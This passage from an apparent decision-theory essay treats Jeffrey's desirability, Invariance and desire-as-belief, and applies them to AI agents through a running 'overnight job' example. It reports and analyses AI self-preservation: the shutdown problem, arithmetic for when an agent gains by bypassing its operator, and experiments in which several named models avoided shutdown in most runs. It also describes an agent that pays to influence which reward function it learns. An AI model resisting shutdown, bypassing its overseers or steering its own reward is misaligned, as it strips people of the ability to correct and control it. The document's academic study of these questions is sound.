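The same method applies to the AI safety question of whether an agent that would rather keep running will resist being turned off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead and prefers better chances of what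 it wants. It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result. Thornley proves that such an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that an agent with enough preferences to be useful will usually have a preference one way or the other, a conclusion he repeats in later work (Thornley, 2025).

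Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that Thornley's setting leaves out the human's request to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to drop it once he asks. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down, and the agent updates its beliefs before it acts. The request is evidence that continuing could have very bad results, so an agent that cares about those results may then prefer to shut down.

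We can put numbers on this with the overnight job. Suppose the agent's credence in A is 0.9, so it prefers to run the job, and the operator asks it to shut down instead. For simplicity, shutting down has the same utilities as leaving the job alone. The agent thinks she would make this request on 90% of the nights when the backup is going to fail and on 10% of the nights when it is going to work. Its new credence in A is

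(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Running the job is now worth 0 and shutting down is worth 1, so the agent prefers to shut down, even though its utilities for outcomes have not changed. The same arithmetic applies if the agent is unsure what the operator wants rather than whether the power works, provided its utilities depend on her wishes. An agent that cared only about finishing jobs could learn just as much about her wishes and still prefer to keep running the job.

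Thorstad also points out that continuing after being asked to stop is a different outcome from continuing when nobody has asked. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences will value the first outcome less. Such an agent cares whether it has interfered with the button, so it breaks one of Thornley's conditions. Its utilities need not have changed here either. It may always have given a low utility to ignoring a request, even though it could not ignore one until somebody made it.

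An agent might still try to stop the operator from making the request. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in *The Off-Switch Game*, using a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. They proved the result mentioned earlier, that such a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human. It strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

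In the overnight example, running the job is better than not running it by 8 with working power and worse by 10 without. At a credence of 0.9, bypassing the operator is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2 more than not running the job. If she always stops the job when it would go badly and never otherwise, letting her decide is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If she makes the wrong choice on 10% of nights of each kind, letting her decide is worth 6.38, which is still better than bypassing her. Once her error rate goes above about 12%, the agent expects to do better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

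Later work has found further limits. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an agent may not value learning, and that even if it does, it may not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) found that when the human and the AI have different information, the AI sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the original result applies only to an agent already trying to serve the human's utility, and nobody has a reliable way to build one.

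Thornley and Thorstad disagree mainly about this last point. An agent that updates on a request does not contradict Thornley's theorem, which applies to whatever preferences the agent has when it acts. The request moves the agent from the case where it tries to prevent the button from being pressed to the case where it tries to get the button pressed. Thorstad accepts this result because he doesn't think it is always bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown. He claims that the theorem gives little reason to expect resistance in a catastrophe unless we also assume that the agent is badly mistaken about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. He thinks people who expect such resistance still have to defend that assumption.

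Thornley doubts that training will make agents care in the right way, because human preferences are complex and developers don't understand well what their systems have learned. An agent trained not to interfere with its shutdown button might learn to avoid only the methods developers tested, such as blocking access to the button, and not others, such as misleading the operator. The aversion might also be too weak to hold when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything we want and still stop when someone urgently warns it of a catastrophe. But Thornley wants assurance that an agent will shut down whenever we want it to, and Thorstad's argument doesn't address that higher standard.

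Thorstad also discusses experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, the resistance disappeared when they told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and also when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

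These results fit the view that a clear request, or a reason for it, changes what a model prefers to do. They do not show that the models changed their credences about the consequences of continuing, because a model trained to follow instructions might comply without changing them. The tasks also involved no serious harm, so the results are weak evidence about how a model would respond in a catastrophe.

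## Whether an outcome that is already expected still has value

The technician's message was good news about the backup power, but it lowered the re-zeroed desirability of working backup power from 5.5 to 1.1. Certainty would have lowered it to 0. These numbers seem to imply that an agent stops caring about anything it can count on. A developer who is confident that her system will always have power might then conclude that its values need not include power.

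The fall comes from where the re-zeroed scale puts its zero. Let q be the agent's credence in A, and keep its credence that the job will run at 0.5. On the fixed scale, A is worth 6 and not-A is worth −5 whatever q is, so the certain proposition is worth 6q − 5(1 − q), or 11q − 5. Re-zeroing subtracts that amount from everything:

Des(A) = 6 − (11q − 5) = 11(1 − q)

Des(not-A) = −5 − (11q − 5) = −11q

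| Credence in A | A, re-zeroed | not-A, re-zeroed | Gap | Certain proposition, fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | −5.5 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | −9.9 | 11 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | −10.89 | 11 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 6 |

As long as both A and not-A are possible, the gap between them stays at 11, because re-zeroing moves both values by the same amount. Not-A is undefined in the last row because Jeffrey's formula would divide by a credence of zero. Bad outcomes behave the same way. If the agent became certain that the backup would fail, the re-zeroed desirability of not-A would rise from −5.5 to 0.

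The re-zeroed desirability of A, which shrinks as A becomes more probable, measures the most utility the agent would give up to make A certain. At a credence of 0.5, the agent expects the night to be worth 0.5. A guarantee of working power would raise that to 6, so the guarantee is worth 5.5. At 0.9 it is worth 6 − 4.9 = 1.1, and at 1 it is worth 0. The gap of 11 between the utility of having power and that of not having it is a different quantity, and it measures how much depends on whether A is true.

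Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson give an everyday example in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). Someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to hear that she will survive, but she would be devastated to hear that she will die. Her survival has a re-zeroed desirability near zero, while her death has a very negative one. They find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not already have.

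### An agent that is sure what it will do

Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker put a sharper version of the puzzle to Jeffrey, in which the agent is certain of its own act. Suppose an agent judges an act to be good, decides to do it and believes nothing can stop it. It should then be certain that it will do the act. But in Jeffrey's theory, any proposition the agent is certain of is exactly as desirable as a tautology, so the agent seems to be indifferent to an act it chose because it judged it good.

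After the technician's message, the overnight agent values running the job at 8 and leaving it alone at 1.8 on the fixed scale. Its re-zeroed values depend on how sure it is that it will run the job:

| Credence in X | X, re-zeroed | not-X, re-zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | −3.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | −5.89 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined |

Bradley thinks the paradox confuses the agent's state of mind before it deliberates with its state of mind afterwards. The agent prefers the act to the certain proposition before deciding and is indifferent between them after deciding, so it never holds both attitudes at once. Decision theory describes the agent's state once it has removed any inconsistency among its attitudes, and a decision disturbs that state and leads to a new one. The contradiction appears only if we require the first state to include the results of the decision. That requirement would mean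 that every rational agent had to know what it was going to do before it thought about it, which would make deliberation pointless.

That answers the charge of inconsistency. The agent also keeps its reason to act as long as there is some chance that it won't carry out its decision, and Bradley points out that there usually is. Running the job becomes less desirable on the re-zeroed scale, but leaving it alone becomes less desirable by the same amount, so the agent still prefers running it by 6.2.

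An agent that is completely certain it will perform an act has no alternative to compare the act with, so it is indifferent to it. Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, considered whether this indifference could make the agent abandon the act halfway through. In the passage that Bradley quotes, he answers that it could not, since "that indifference is predicated on the very fact that you are enacting" it. If the agent did stop for this reason, it would have been wrong to be certain that it would continue.

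Jeffrey's answer works for an agent that compares its options, but it would not work for a program with the rule "continue only while the current act is worth more than zero". That program would run the job at a credence of 0.95 in X and halt at a credence of 1, even if neither the power supply nor its utilities had changed. The rule should compare continuing with stopping, so the program needs a value for stopping even when it is sure that it won't stop.

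### Does learning that something is true change its desirability?

Philosophers have argued about the general question under the name of Invariance, the claim that a proposition's desirability does not change when the agent learns that it is true. In symbols, where Des_A is the agent's desirability function after it learns A,

Des_A(A) = Des(A)

David Lewis relied on Invariance in a well-known argument about desires and beliefs about the good. In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), Stefánsson argued that Invariance is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory and fails on the most common interpretations of desirability. He and Bradley developed the case in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*.

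Their argument starts from Jeffrey's averaging rule. The certain proposition T is equivalent to "A or not-A", so

Des(T) = Des(A) × Cr(A) + Des(not-A) × Cr(not-A)

As the credence in A approaches 1, the second term disappears and the desirability of A approaches that of T. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that the desirability of T is constant, though it need not be zero, because T's truth is never news and makes no difference to anything. The desirability of A must therefore change, so Invariance is false unless A was already exactly as desirable as T.

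The averaging rule shows only that the values of A and T become equal, not which one changes. On the re-zeroed scale, T stays at 0 and A falls from 5.5 to 0. On the fixed scale, A stays at 6 and T rises from 0.5 to 6. The argument against Invariance therefore depends on the premise that the value of T is constant.

Bradley and Stefánsson support the premise with two ways of thinking about desire. One is the value of news, as in the case of surviving the day. The other comes from economists, who often measure how much someone wants a thing by what she would give up to get it. Someone who would give up something valuable to make A true would give up less, or nothing, once she knew A was already true.

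### Value added and total value

Philosophers also disagree about what it means to value one thing on the supposition of another. Bradley's conditional desirability measures what X adds if A is true, which came to 4 for the overnight job with working power. The rival measure, which Jeffrey and James Joyce have both used, is the value of X and A together, which is 9.5 for the same job on the re-zeroed scale. If A is supposed true, A itself adds nothing on Bradley's measure, but on the rival measure it keeps the value it had before, as Invariance requires.

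Both measures rank options identically on any one supposition, so we cannot use preferences to choose between them. Bradley gives other reasons for his measure, including one about prices. Suppose the agent buys working power for 5.5 and then, on the supposition that it has working power, pays 9.5 for the job to run. It has paid 15 for a combination it values at 9.5, so a seller could buy the combination back for 9.5 and keep a profit of 5.5. Bradley admits that the argument is rough, because nobody can buy and sell truths and the value of money is not proportional to its amount.

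Bradley also argues that his measure gives a better account of independence. It is natural to call X independent of Y if supposing Y does not change the desirability of X. On the rival measure, every proposition is then independent of itself, and X can be independent of Y even when Y is not independent of X. For example, supposing that the backup works does not change the value of "the job runs and the backup works", which already includes it, but the value of a working backup rises from 5.5 to 9.5 if we suppose that the job runs on it. On Bradley's measure, independence always holds in both directions.

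Bradley's third reason concerns changes of attitude. Someone who decides to get fit may come to welcome a long walk to work, while a phone call to her mother on the way adds as much to the walk as it always did. Bradley's measure shows that her attitude to the call is unchanged, whereas the rival measure gives the total value of the walk and the call, which has gone up.

These arguments show that value added is useful and that a price should not include the value of things the buyer already has, but they do not show that total value is a mistake. Anyone who knows the totals can subtract to find the value added, including in the case of the walk.

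Joyce (2021) defended total value, arguing that an event can keep a nonzero desirability when the agent knows or assumes it will happen. In his reply, *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022), Bradley accepts that both Joyce's kind of measure and his own can be of interest. He compares his own with conditional probability. The probability of getting wet given that it rains leaves out how probable rain is, and he thinks the desirability of getting wet given rain should likewise leave out how desirable rain is. He finds it odd that Joyce uses a relative measure for probability and an absolute one for desirability.

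Joyce argues for the absolute measure with an example about choice. Someone is deciding whether to go birding or surfing and doesn't know whether her friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce thinks she should compare how good her overall situation is on the supposition that she goes birding with how good it is on the supposition that she goes surfing. She is evaluating the same thing, the way things are, under each supposition. A measure of value added cannot make this comparison, because the way things are adds nothing to itself and so scores zero under both.

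Bradley replies that she doesn't have to compare anything across suppositions. She can value each combination of activity and equipment from her current point of view, then average these values using the probability of each piece of equipment given each activity. This gives her the values of two prospects, birding and surfing, from a single point of view. He grants that people can compare values across suppositions, but he doesn't think decision theory should derive its numbers from such comparisons. People seem to need at least rough numbers before they can make them.

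The two accounts require the same calculation for making the choice. In the overnight example, before the message, Joyce would say that the agent's situation is worth 0 supposing that it runs the job and 1 supposing that it doesn't. Bradley would say that running the job is worth 0 and leaving it alone is worth 1. The agent leaves the job alone on both accounts.

### A difference of scale

Schwarz, replying to Stefánsson in 2014, argues that the two sides in the dispute over Invariance are measuring the same thing on different scales, a point he credits to Jeffrey's 1977 paper. If outcome utilities stay the same, Invariance follows from the definition of desirability. Conditioning on A gives the outcomes the same weights that the formula for Des(A) already used, so the average can't change. If the certain proposition has to stay at zero instead, A's desirability must become zero when the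 agent learns A. Both derivations are valid, but their assumptions about what stays constant are compatible only if Des(A) was already zero.

Schwarz's example has two equally probable worlds, w1 with a value of +1 and w2 with a value of −1. The agent learns that w2 is actual. If the original values are preserved, w2 is still worth −1. (Schwarz's post gives +1 here, but this is a sign error.) If the certain proposition is held at zero, w2 is worth 0. The news is bad either way, but on the fixed scale it appears as a drop in the average from 0 to −1, while on the re-zeroed scale it appears only in how far the zero has moved.

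Schwarz compares the dispute to asking whether it will be true tomorrow that it is "today". The answer depends on whether "today" refers to the day of speaking or moves along with the day in question. Both readings make sense, but switching between them mid-argument causes confusion. He prefers the fixed reading, but thinks that no fact about desirability makes it the correct one. Ordinary intuitions support both readings. If people suppose that they already have B, the amount they would pay for A suggests value added, while how happy they would be to learn A suggests total value.

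*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* comes close to agreeing. It rejects Invariance but attributes the failure to the choice of zero and says the ranking of worlds from better to worse doesn't change. It adds that this won't persuade someone who treats desirability numbers as basic facts rather than as a way of representing such a ranking. Bradley and Stefánsson find that view implausible. Scientists regard numbers for length and temperature as representations of comparisons such as "longer than" and "warmer than", and anyone who thinks desirability is different has to explain where its numbers come from and how to measure them.

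Schwarz's diagnosis seems right about preferences, because no choice described so far depends on which scale the agent uses. The remaining question is which quantity should be called "desire". However, his comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit makes the scales look more alike than they are. Celsius and Fahrenheit both have a fixed zero, while the re-zeroed scale is more like a thermometer that someone resets to zero every morning. It can show that the kitchen is warmer than the cellar, but Monday's reading can't be compared with Tuesday's unless someone has recorded how far the zero moved. On the re-zeroed scale, the number for "job runs, backup works" falls from 9.5 to 5.1 when the agent's credence in A rises to 0.9, although its outcome utility stays at 10.

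A different quantity, which Schwarz calls choiceworthiness, can fail to be invariant even without a change of scale. Causal decision theorists use it to evaluate acts. It weights outcomes by how probable they would be if the agent did the act, ignoring anything the act is only evidence for. Suppose the overnight agent thinks that some hidden cause makes it run the job mostly on nights when the power is good. Its credence in A is 0.9 given that it runs the job, 0.1 given that it doesn't, and 0.5 overall, but the job has no effect on the power. Running the job then has a desirability of 8 and a choiceworthiness of 0. If the agent learns that it will run the job, its credence in A rises to 0.9 and the choiceworthiness of running the job rises to 8, though the outcome utilities and the zero stay the same. Choiceworthiness rises because the agent now has evidence about the power that the causal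 calculation had left out.

### Being glad of what is certain

People are often glad about things they have no doubt about, such as having recovered from an illness. The re-zeroed scale assigns the recovery a value of zero, and the fixed scale gives it some positive number that means little on its own. Gladness seems to involve comparing how things are with how they would have been otherwise. An agent that is certain of A can't make this comparison with ordinary conditional credences, because it has no such credences given not-A.

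The system can make the comparison by supposing something contrary to fact. Bradley, following Joyce, distinguishes this from supposing that something is in fact true. If you suppose that you won't in fact have enough money for the rent at the end of the month, you should keep as many of your current beliefs as you can. If you suppose, contrary to fact, that it had rained yesterday, you may have to give up your belief that you went for a walk, even if your feet are still sore from it. You keep your general ideas about how the world works and change particular facts to fit the supposition.

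Suppose the overnight agent is certain that the backup works but doesn't know whether the job will run. Its situation is worth 6. If the backup had failed and everything else had been the same, it would have been worth −5. The difference of 11 measures how glad the agent should be to have power, and being certain of the power doesn't reduce that value.

The answer depends on what else would have been different. If the agent is also certain that it will run the job, its situation is worth 10. If the backup had failed without the agent knowing, the agent would have run the job anyway and ended up with −10, which is 20 worse. If the agent had known about the failure, it would have left the job alone and ended up with 0, which is only 10 worse. The agent needs opinions about what would have happened, and it may have little evidence about that.

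In these comparisons, the agent's utilities concern only what actually happens. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, consider people who value an outcome differently depending on what else could have happened. Someone who took an exciting but risky job and became unemployed may find unemployment worse because she could have had a secure job. When a hospital has one kidney and two patients with an equal claim to it, most people would find the death of the patient who doesn't receive it less bad if a fair lottery had decided, because that patient had a chance.

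They use this to explain the Allais paradox, in which many people make two choices that expected utility theory cannot reconcile. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each lottery pays as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 34 | Tickets 35 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

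Many people prefer L2 to L1, and L3 to L4. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so it cancels out when we compare expected utilities. The first preference requires 34 × u(£2,400) to be greater than u(£0) + 33 × u(£2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utilities for the sums of money satisfy both.

A natural explanation is that getting nothing is worse when you have turned down a guaranteed £2,400. Someone who draws ticket 1 in L1 knows she could have had the £2,400, whereas someone who gets nothing from L3 would probably have got nothing from L4 either. Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory with propositions about what would have happened, and show that a person can have both preferences and still maximise desirability.

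Some defenders of the standard theory think that only what actually happens should matter. John Broome asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. The kidney lottery is a fairly good answer, since the patient's chance of getting the kidney seems to matter even though the patient didn't get it. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility in the standard sense. If a person cares about what could have happened, the descriptions of outcomes need to include it, as in "nothing, after turning down £2,400 for certain". With these fuller descriptions, the formula for desirability works as before.

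Even with this extension, anything certain has a value of zero on the re-zeroed scale. If an agent is certain that the backup works and that it would have failed without last week's repair, the combination of the two is also certain, so its value is zero. The agent's gladness about the repair still comes from comparing its situation with what it would have been without the repair.

### The developer's expectations and the system's

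The following claims about AI systems apply the definitions rather than report experimental findings. Every re-zeroed value depends on somebody's credences. When the developer is certain of the backup power and the system's credence is 0.5, A has a re-zeroed value of 0 for her and 5.5 for the system. On the fixed scale, where nothing is subtracted, A has a value of 6 for both. Her certainty means that she has nothing left to gain from A, but it doesn't affect how much the system has left to gain.

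Suppose she writes the system's values herself and enters 0 for A, because she takes it for granted. She leaves not-A blank, because she has ruled it out, and the program treats the blank as 0. The system can give up 1 unit of value for a maintenance check that would raise the chance of working power from 0.5 to 0.9. By the values she entered, the night is worth 0 with or without the check, so the check looks like a loss of 1. By the outcome utilities, the check raises the value of the night from 0.5 to 4.9, so the system turns down a gain of 4.4 to avoid a loss of 1. This resembles the copied-table error, but here the missing value causes the system to neglect something instead of choosing the wrong action.

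Assigning 0 to A does no harm if the difference in value between A and not-A stays the same. If she had entered 0 for A and −11 for not-A, the expected value would have been −5.5 without the check and −1.1 with it, again a gain of 4.4. That figure assumes that the job is as likely to run as not, whatever the system learns. If the system can choose whether to run the job, the check is worth 7, because it changes the best option from leaving the job alone, with a value of 1, to running it, with a value of 8.

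Expecting a bad outcome doesn't remove an agent's reason to prevent it if it finds a way. A developer could make the opposite mistake by hoping that a system will become indifferent to an event it fully expects. Suppose the overnight agent is 99% sure that the backup will fail. The re-zeroed desirability of failure is then −0.11, which looks like indifference. But working power has a re-zeroed desirability of 10.89, so the agent would give up almost 11 units of desirability to guarantee it. The same applies to a system that expects to be shut down and would prefer to keep running.

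### Comparing possible futures

The choice of scale matters most in planning. A planning program often simulates several possible futures, works out the probabilities it would assign in each, and gives each future a score. Suppose it re-zeroes its desirabilities within each future, so that whatever is certain there scores 0. Then any future in which everything that affects its utilities is settled scores 0, because the true description of that future is certain. "Job runs, backup works" and "job runs, backup fails" both score 0, although their utilities are 10 and −10, so the planner would have no basis for preferring one to the other.

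If only the power is settled, the fixed scale gives 6 for a future with A and −5 for a future without it, but the re-zeroed scale gives 0 for both. This kind of comparison led Joyce to want an absolute measure, since the planner is asking how good its whole situation would be under different suppositions. Bradley's advice to compare the futures from the agent's present point of view also avoids the problem.

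A designer who wants to keep the re-zeroed scale can record how far the zero moves at each update, which is the quantity k from the update rule. If A becomes certain, k is 5.5, and if not-A becomes certain, k is −5.5. This restores the gap of 11 between the good future and the bad one, which a planner loses if it discards k. The values of k also add up over several updates. When the credence in A goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1, k is first 4.4 and then 1.1, for a total of 5.5. Adding this to the initial 0.5 gives 6, as on the fixed scale.

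### The baseline in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also use a zero point that moves with expectations. The return is the total reward a system collects over an episode, and the policy is the rule that sets how probable each action is. Many training methods subtract a baseline from the return before adjusting the policy. The baseline is usually an estimate of the expected return in that situation. An action becomes more probable if the return was above the baseline and less probable if it was below.

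If the overnight agent gets a return of 10 when the baseline was 10, the difference is 0, and the episode gives it no reason to change what it does. The difference is also 0 when the return and the baseline are both −10, even though that outcome is worse. An expected return still counts toward the total reward, so a policy that reliably earns 10 is better than one that reliably earns 2.

An action's advantage is its expected return minus the policy's average expected return in the same situation. It can exactly equal the action's re-zeroed desirability. Suppose the power works with a probability of 0.9 and the policy runs the job half the time. Running the job has an expected return of 8 and leaving it alone has 1.8, so the average is 4.9 and the advantages are 3.1 and −3.1. These are the re-zeroed desirabilities of X and not-X after the technician's message. If training makes the policy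 run the job every time, the average rises to 8 and the advantage of running the job falls to 0. This is the Spohn-Bolker paradox again, and the answer is the same. Running the job is still 6.2 better than leaving it alone.

Subtracting a baseline, like re-zeroing within a single state of belief, takes the same number away from every action available in a situation, so it doesn't affect which action is better. People subtract it to make the adjustments less noisy.

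Treating the resulting signal, return minus expectation, as the system's utility would be a mistake, because a system with that utility would do best by expecting very little. It would score 12 for a return of 2 when it expected −10, but 0 for a return of 10 when it expected 10.

The baseline may also be unrelated to what the system itself expects. Some methods estimate it with a separate network. Some methods for language models use the average score of several replies to the same prompt, so if every reply gets the same score, the signal is 0 whether the replies were all excellent or all terrible. These expectations are part of the training procedure, and the trained model may have different credences or, on some questions, none.

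Finally, the signal determines how training changes the system's weights, which is a separate matter from what the system comes to value as a result. Once a system does something reliably and the baseline has adjusted to match, the signals for that behaviour are close to zero, so a developer who read them as utilities would conclude that the system cared least about the behaviour it had learned most thoroughly.

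## Agents that treat their values as something to learn

So far, the overnight agent has been unsure about the power but sure of its outcome utilities. An agent can also be unsure about what is good. A shift in its credences about value then changes its valuations directly, even if it learns nothing new about the consequences of its acts. Designers are interested in such agents because nobody can write down in full what people want. The idea raises the older philosophical question of whether a rational agent's desires can match its beliefs about what is good.

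### Desire as belief

David Hume denied that any belief rationally requires a corresponding desire, as Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain. David Lewis gave one opposing view a precise form, the desire-as-belief thesis, in order to refute it. The thesis holds that a rational agent desires a proposition exactly as much as it believes the proposition to be good. If Å is the proposition that A is good,

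Des(A) = Cr(Å)

Credences lie between 0 and 1, so desirabilities must use the same range here, with 0 for what is certainly bad and 1 for what is certainly good. Lewis's argument, in the version that *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* sets out, has four steps:

1. If the thesis is a requirement of rationality, it must hold both before and after the agent learns A.
2. By Invariance, learning A does not change the desirability of A.
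3. Learning A therefore cannot change the credence in Å, so A and Å must be probabilistically independent.
4. The agent can learn something that makes them dependent.

For example, suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the backup power works (A) and a credence of 0.5 that working power would be good (Å), and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a credence of 0.25. If the agent learns that at least one of A and Å is true, it rules out the combination in which both are false, and the other three have a credence of 1/3 each.

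| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in Å | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence in Å given A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By the thesis, the agent now desires A to degree 2/3. If it then learns A, its credence in Å falls to 1/2, so the thesis requires its desire to fall to 1/2 as well. But Invariance requires the desire to stay at 2/3. The agent therefore cannot update by conditioning and satisfy both the thesis and Invariance.

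Hájek and Pettit point out that the two credences can differ widely, and that either can be the larger, so loosening the thesis to require only approximate equality doesn't help. If the agent had instead learned that A and Å are not both true, its credence in Å would have been 1/3, but its credence in Å given A would have been 0.

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 2, since Invariance fails on the re-zeroed scale. Lewis argued for Invariance without mentioning scales. He held that a fully specific possibility already includes the truth about what is good, so an agent can value it without consulting its own opinions about what is good. His example is a possibility in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer it forever. Lewis said he valued this possibility highly and gave it almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that his argument depends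 on propositions that evaluate themselves, such as a complete description of the world that includes the claim that its own truth would be good. Someone can believe in facts about goodness without accepting such propositions.

They think the simple thesis also fails because it allows only two levels of goodness, while desires come in many strengths. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard, and saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. By the thesis, your credence that it would be good to save both must be twice your credence that it would be good to save Ann. No credence can exceed 1, so you could be at most 50% sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, you could be at most 1/6 sure about each of them.

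John Broome's alternative, desire-as-expectation, allows any number of levels. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then

Des(A) = Σ i × Cr(Gᵢ | A)

In the original overnight example, the levels are 10, 2, 0 and −10. Given that the job runs, the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of levels 10 and −10, so running the job has a desirability of 0, as before. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's once the agent sorts possible worlds by how good they are.

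This creates a puzzle for them. Conditioning on A leaves every credence given A unchanged, so Broome's formula seems to imply Invariance, which they reject. They answer that the worlds belonging to each level can change. On the re-zeroed scale, the technician's message moved "job runs, backup works" from level 9.5 to level 5.1. On the fixed scale, each world keeps its level and Invariance holds, but Broome's formula still avoids Lewis's argument because it uses credences given A. In the table above, the credence in Å given A is 1/2 throughout. Lewis's argument therefore counts against matching a desire for A to the *unconditional* belief that A is good, but leaves other links between desire and belief possible.

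Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep both the simple thesis and Invariance by separating facts from values. They describe each possible world as a pair, made up of the non-evaluative facts and the facts about what is good. If the agent's credence in every pair is the product of its credences in the two parts, no factual discovery can change its evaluative beliefs. The thesis and Invariance are then consistent for factual propositions whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter. Lewis's counterexample requires the agent to learn "A or Å", which combines a factual proposition with an evaluative one.

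Bradley and List think Invariance is no longer plausible when facts and values are correlated. They imagine a decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump. She prefers worlds in which being a good athlete depends more on jumping than on sprinting. If she supposes that she will run a fast 100 metres, she might prefer the opposite.

An agent that has to learn values from evidence needs the correlations between facts and values that Bradley and List exclude. An operator's words and actions are facts, so if facts and values were independent, the agent could learn nothing from them about what is good.

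Hájek and Pettit avoid the clash differently, by letting the proposition Å ("A is good") vary with the agent's state of mind. When the agent's credences change, Å can become a different proposition, so the equation still holds. Lewis had anticipated this move and thought it too easy. For almost any desirability between 0 and 1, some proposition will have a matching credence, but that doesn't make it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that several ethical theories already hold that what counts as good depends partly on the mental state of the person judging.

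If what is good is a fixed fact, an agent can be wrong about it and can use evidence to correct the mistake. But if what counts as good depends on the agent's own state, the agent may be able to change it by changing that state.

### Credences over utility functions

Suppose the overnight agent is certain that the backup power works but doesn't know whether the operator needs the job's results. It has two candidates for her utility function:

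| | She needs the results | She doesn't need them |
|---|---|---|
| Job runs | 10 | 0 |
| No job | 2 | 2 |

The agent values each option by averaging the option's value under each candidate, weighted by its credence in that candidate. When its credence that she needs the results is 0.5, running the job is worth 5 and leaving it alone is worth 2. If a message from her lowers that credence to 0.1, running the job is worth 1, so the agent prefers to leave it alone.

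The value of "job runs, backup works" has dropped from 5 to 1, although it previously counted as a complete outcome with a constant utility. It is no longer complete because it doesn't specify whether the operator needs the results, which the agent now cares about. Once the outcomes include this detail, their utilities stay at 10, 0, 2 and 2, and the change of preference is belief-driven. The rules for updating desirabilities apply as before.

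Averaging the candidates requires a common scale, which preferences alone do not determine. Multiplying every number in the right-hand column by 10 would not change the preferences that column represents. But at a credence of 0.5, leaving the job alone would then be worth 11, while running it would still be worth 5.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) faced this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* when they trained agents whose credence was split between moral theories, such as utilitarianism and theories based on rules. For theories with no common scale, they propose voting methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. One method divides each theory's values by how much they typically vary. If the agent faced only the choice about the job, this would give the two columns equal strength, and the agent would run the job only at a credence above 0.5,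 instead of above 0.2 with the original numbers. Another method gives each theory a budget of votes, but it can ignore how much is at stake according to each theory. They kept the credences fixed during training and left it to future research to have agents revise them from experience.

### Learning a fact or adopting an answer

An agent can revise its values in two ways that look alike. It can treat the correct utility function as a fixed fact and gather evidence about it, or it can run a learning process and adopt whatever utility function results.

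Suppose the overnight agent can consult a manager before deciding, but doing so lowers its utility by 1. It already knows that she will say the operator needs the results, because she says this about every job. Its credence that the operator needs them is 0.5.

A Bayesian agent gains nothing by asking. The manager would give the same answer whether or not it was true, so the agent's credence would stay at 0.5. Asking and then running the job is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and running it without asking is worth 5.

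A second agent adopts the manager's answer as its reward function, and if it hasn't asked, it gives each candidate a weight of one half. It expects 5 if it doesn't ask and 10 − 1 = 9 if it does, so it asks, giving up 1 to determine which reward function it will be scored by. But asking makes the outcome worse whether or not the operator needs the results. The agent gets 9 instead of 10 if she does, and −1 instead of 0 if she doesn't. If the manager always gave the opposite answer, this agent wouldn't ask, since it could then get at most 2 − 1 = 1.

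Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of the difference. They define a learning process by the probability it assigns to each reward function R after each complete history h, which is everything the agent has done and observed. An agent that maximises the reward it ends up learning gives a policy the value

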